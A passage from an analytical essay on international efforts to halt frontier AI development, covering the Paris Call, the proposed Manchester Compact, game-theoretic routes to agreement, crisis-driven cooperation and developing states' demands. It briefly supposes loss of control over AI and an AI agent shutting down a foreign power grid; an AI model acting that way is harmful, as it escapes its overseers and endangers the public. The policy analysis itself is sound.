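- Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, and called for more use of open-source AI.

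All four proposed some form of incident reporting or disclosure. Xinhua's account includes no proposed procedure for an emergency halt, although Amodei's verification system would be useful for one.

The companies have interests in these proposals. A single global standard would be cheaper for OpenAI and Anthropic than dozens of national ones, and they can afford tests that might be a heavy burden for a smaller competitor. Verification would also constrain their Chinese rivals. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it would gain from wider use of them. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe-by-design AI, so he has a professional stake in that approach. Still, incident reporting would expose the companies' own failures, so self-interest does not explain everything they asked for.

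The speakers disagreed about who is responsible for the race. Amodei had called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea but did not help work out the details. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

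If the companies are in a stag hunt, both sides have a point, because any company can stop, but one that stops alone loses ground and leaves the danger in place. A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown should welcome inspection of its training runs, because inspection would make its promise believable to the others. A company that only wants its rivals to slow down would make the same promise but resist inspection.

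### What the Paris Call commits anyone to

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

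The Call's most relevant commitment for a halt is that developers will build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment explicitly includes training and internal use, which many national laws barely cover. A company that keeps it could carry out a halt quickly. But the Call does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism, and it gives no government the right to order or test a shutdown.

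The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could help countries that do little testing of their own. Developers also commit to disclose known risks, but they commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse it.

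The Call also commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little in a country without such standards.

The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and early warnings about incidents. In the specific text, however, they only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments do promise secure channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage across borders.

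According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety centre CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. The criticism is fair, because the Call has no deadlines, common risk limits, inspections or penalties. In the two-state game, it makes a halt technically easier for some companies but hardly changes the payoffs. It could change beliefs a little if outsiders could watch a signatory test its shutdown mechanism.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

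The Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026 in his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

The proposal does not yet bind anyone, including Britain. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory at home.

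The G20 has one large advantage over the Paris meeting because its members include both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The American government could insist on removing anything that looked like global governance, or stay out of the agreement.

### Five routes to an agreement

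The UN-centred system that the World Internet Conference favours would include almost every state, so small countries would have a say in the rules and no bloc could present its own standards as the world's. The United States and China might also find its results harder to dismiss than a rival's. Interest is high. AI was mentioned in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

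But the UN can't make the United States, the largest AI power, take part. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Wilkinson and colleagues warn that UN consensus negotiations tend to produce only what the least willing state will accept. A universal treaty could therefore take years and still contain no inspections.

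A coalition of willing states could start sooner. Its members could agree on tests, warn each other about incidents and eventually bar companies from selling untested models in their markets. That bar would give American and Chinese developers that want foreign customers a reason to have their models tested. The coalition would also give other states a working system to join later. The Montreal Protocol began with about two dozen signatories, but they included the United States and other major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI coalition without the United States and China would lack the main producers of frontier models, and its members might hesitate to close their markets to models that their own companies depend on.

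An agreement between the United States and China would avoid this problem. Two governments can also negotiate more easily than 193. These two have shown that they can settle narrow matters while disagreeing about global governance. They agreed in September to create an incident channel, and in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Other states would have little influence over a deal between the two powers, although they would be affected by it. The two powers might use safety rules to protect their lead over everyone else. If one secretly trained a model, the other might be the only country entitled to investigate.

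Some campaigners want a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. In October 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it.

The argument for halting is simple if nobody can control such a system. Suppose that building it causes a disaster worth −10 to both states, whoever builds it. A state that continues gets −10 whatever the other does. A state that halts gets 3 if the other halts too and −10 otherwise. Halting is therefore never worse and may be much better, so a state has reason to halt even if it doesn't trust its rival.

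Governments disagree about whether superintelligence could be controlled. A government that expects to control it may see an enormous advantage in building it first, which puts that government back in the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty to halt development would also have to last for years, and current methods could probably verify a halt on large training runs for only a few months. If the danger turned out to be smaller than the treaty's supporters feared, it would have needlessly delayed medicines and other benefits.

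Deterrence could work even between governments that distrust each other too much to sign an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead through AI. The attacks could start with hacking and extend to bombing data centres if that failed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If sabotage had a 70% chance of reducing the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 0, the expected payoff would be 1.2, and a state might prefer to halt.

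Sabotage would be dangerous, though, because a government would have to guess from secret evidence when a rival was close to a decisive lead, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. It is also less useful against a small hidden site or a model whose weights are already stored in several places. And since companies rent data centres abroad, an attack might hit a country outside the dispute.

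These routes can be combined. The coalition could develop tests and reporting rules now, the United States and China could adopt some of them in a narrow agreement, and the UN could later open that agreement to all states. This seems the most plausible path to a halt mechanism, but it still depends on both governments deciding they want one.

### Whether it takes a crisis

In a March 2026 paper, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that states will act without a shock. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. An AI crisis, such as a failure of the financial system or a loss of control over AI, could make cooperation possible for a short time, before attention moved on and the usual interests returned.

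Their main case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The financial crisis led to a new international board for financial stability and stricter rules for banks. WannaCry, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and they treat it as a warning.

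They conclude that four things determine whether a crisis leads to good rules: whether people see it as a shared problem, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. They therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance, give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, develop shutdown tools and set up diplomatic back-channels. They also want companies to share more information with governments, and officials to plan how to explain a crisis without causing panic.

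The two-state game helps explain why preparation matters. A disaster might convince governments that continuing alone is worth 2 rather than 4, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But each government would still need to believe that the other would halt. If nobody had built a means of checking beforehand, both might continue despite their new view of the danger.

The historical evidence that states may need a crisis before they agree is weaker than the argument for it. The researchers picked three crises, which cannot show how often crises lead to agreement or how often states agree without one. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without waiting for a disaster, and in 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. However, many governments saw limited military value in those weapons, and the biological weapons treaty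 has no inspection system. The claim that a crisis may be necessary is more convincing for something as valuable as frontier AI.

Events since March support part of the argument. After the break-ins of May to July 2026, governments produced the leaders' call, the Security Council meeting, the US-China agreement on an incident channel, the Paris Call and the Manchester proposal within about ten weeks. Some of these might have happened anyway, because the General Assembly meets every September and Britain was due to lead the G20. But the incidents gave governments something specific to discuss, and several of the new initiatives concern incident reporting.

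Those moves also show that states can make modest progress without a catastrophe, which Wilkinson and colleagues allow for in narrow areas. None of them created a binding duty to halt. Kratsios spoke to the Council before and after the summer's incidents, and the American position hardly changed. The break-ins, which killed nobody, were apparently enough to start talks about reporting but not to make Washington accept international limits.

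Waiting for something worse would be reckless, and the paper does not recommend it. The world might not recover from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. A crisis could also divide states instead of uniting them. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing might suspect an attack, and each government might speed up its own AI programme out of fear. Governments should prepare the paper's tools now and use them for small incidents, to learn whether they work before a large one.

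### What states without frontier developers want in return

A halt would need help from countries that have no frontier developers. They can refuse to host secret data centres, stop smuggled chips at their ports, report incidents and close their markets to a company that breaks the rules. If they stay out, a developer evading the halt could move there. Several things these countries have asked for could be part of a bargain.

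The first reason states hold back is unequal access to AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, representatives warned that AI could deepen inequality in developing regions, especially Africa, because of limited data and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules to ensure AI benefits humanity*. A halt that stopped new data centres everywhere could make this gap permanent. To avoid this, an agreement could exempt modest amounts of computing and guarantee poorer countries cheap use of models that had passed the tests.

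Access through a developer's servers keeps the weights secure, but it leaves users dependent on a foreign company and its government. After the worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, governments would have good reason to ask for advance notice of a shutdown. Open weights would give them more independence but would also spread any dangerous abilities the model has.

These countries also need expertise, including staff trained to take part in joint tests. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity, and the secretary-general later reported on voluntary ways to pay for it. Rich states can easily agree to voluntary funding and later stop it. A halt agreement could require members with frontier developers to pay for testers and emergency staff elsewhere, just as richer countries finance the Montreal Protocol's fund.

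Finally, they want a vote. China supports a larger voice for developing countries in AI governance, and the World Internet Conference includes their representation in its proposed framework. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why access alone may not satisfy them. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. The treaty also requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons but not of those that have them. Under an AI agreement with the same imbalance, Kenya would have to open its data centres to inspectors but OpenAI would not.

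The Montreal Protocol's fund offers a fairer model. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and if they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group. An AI body could use this rule for decisions about spending, tests and new members. The United States and China would be much less likely to accept it for orders to halt their own companies. Other states might settle for the right to call an emergency meeting, see the evidence and send an inspector of their choice.
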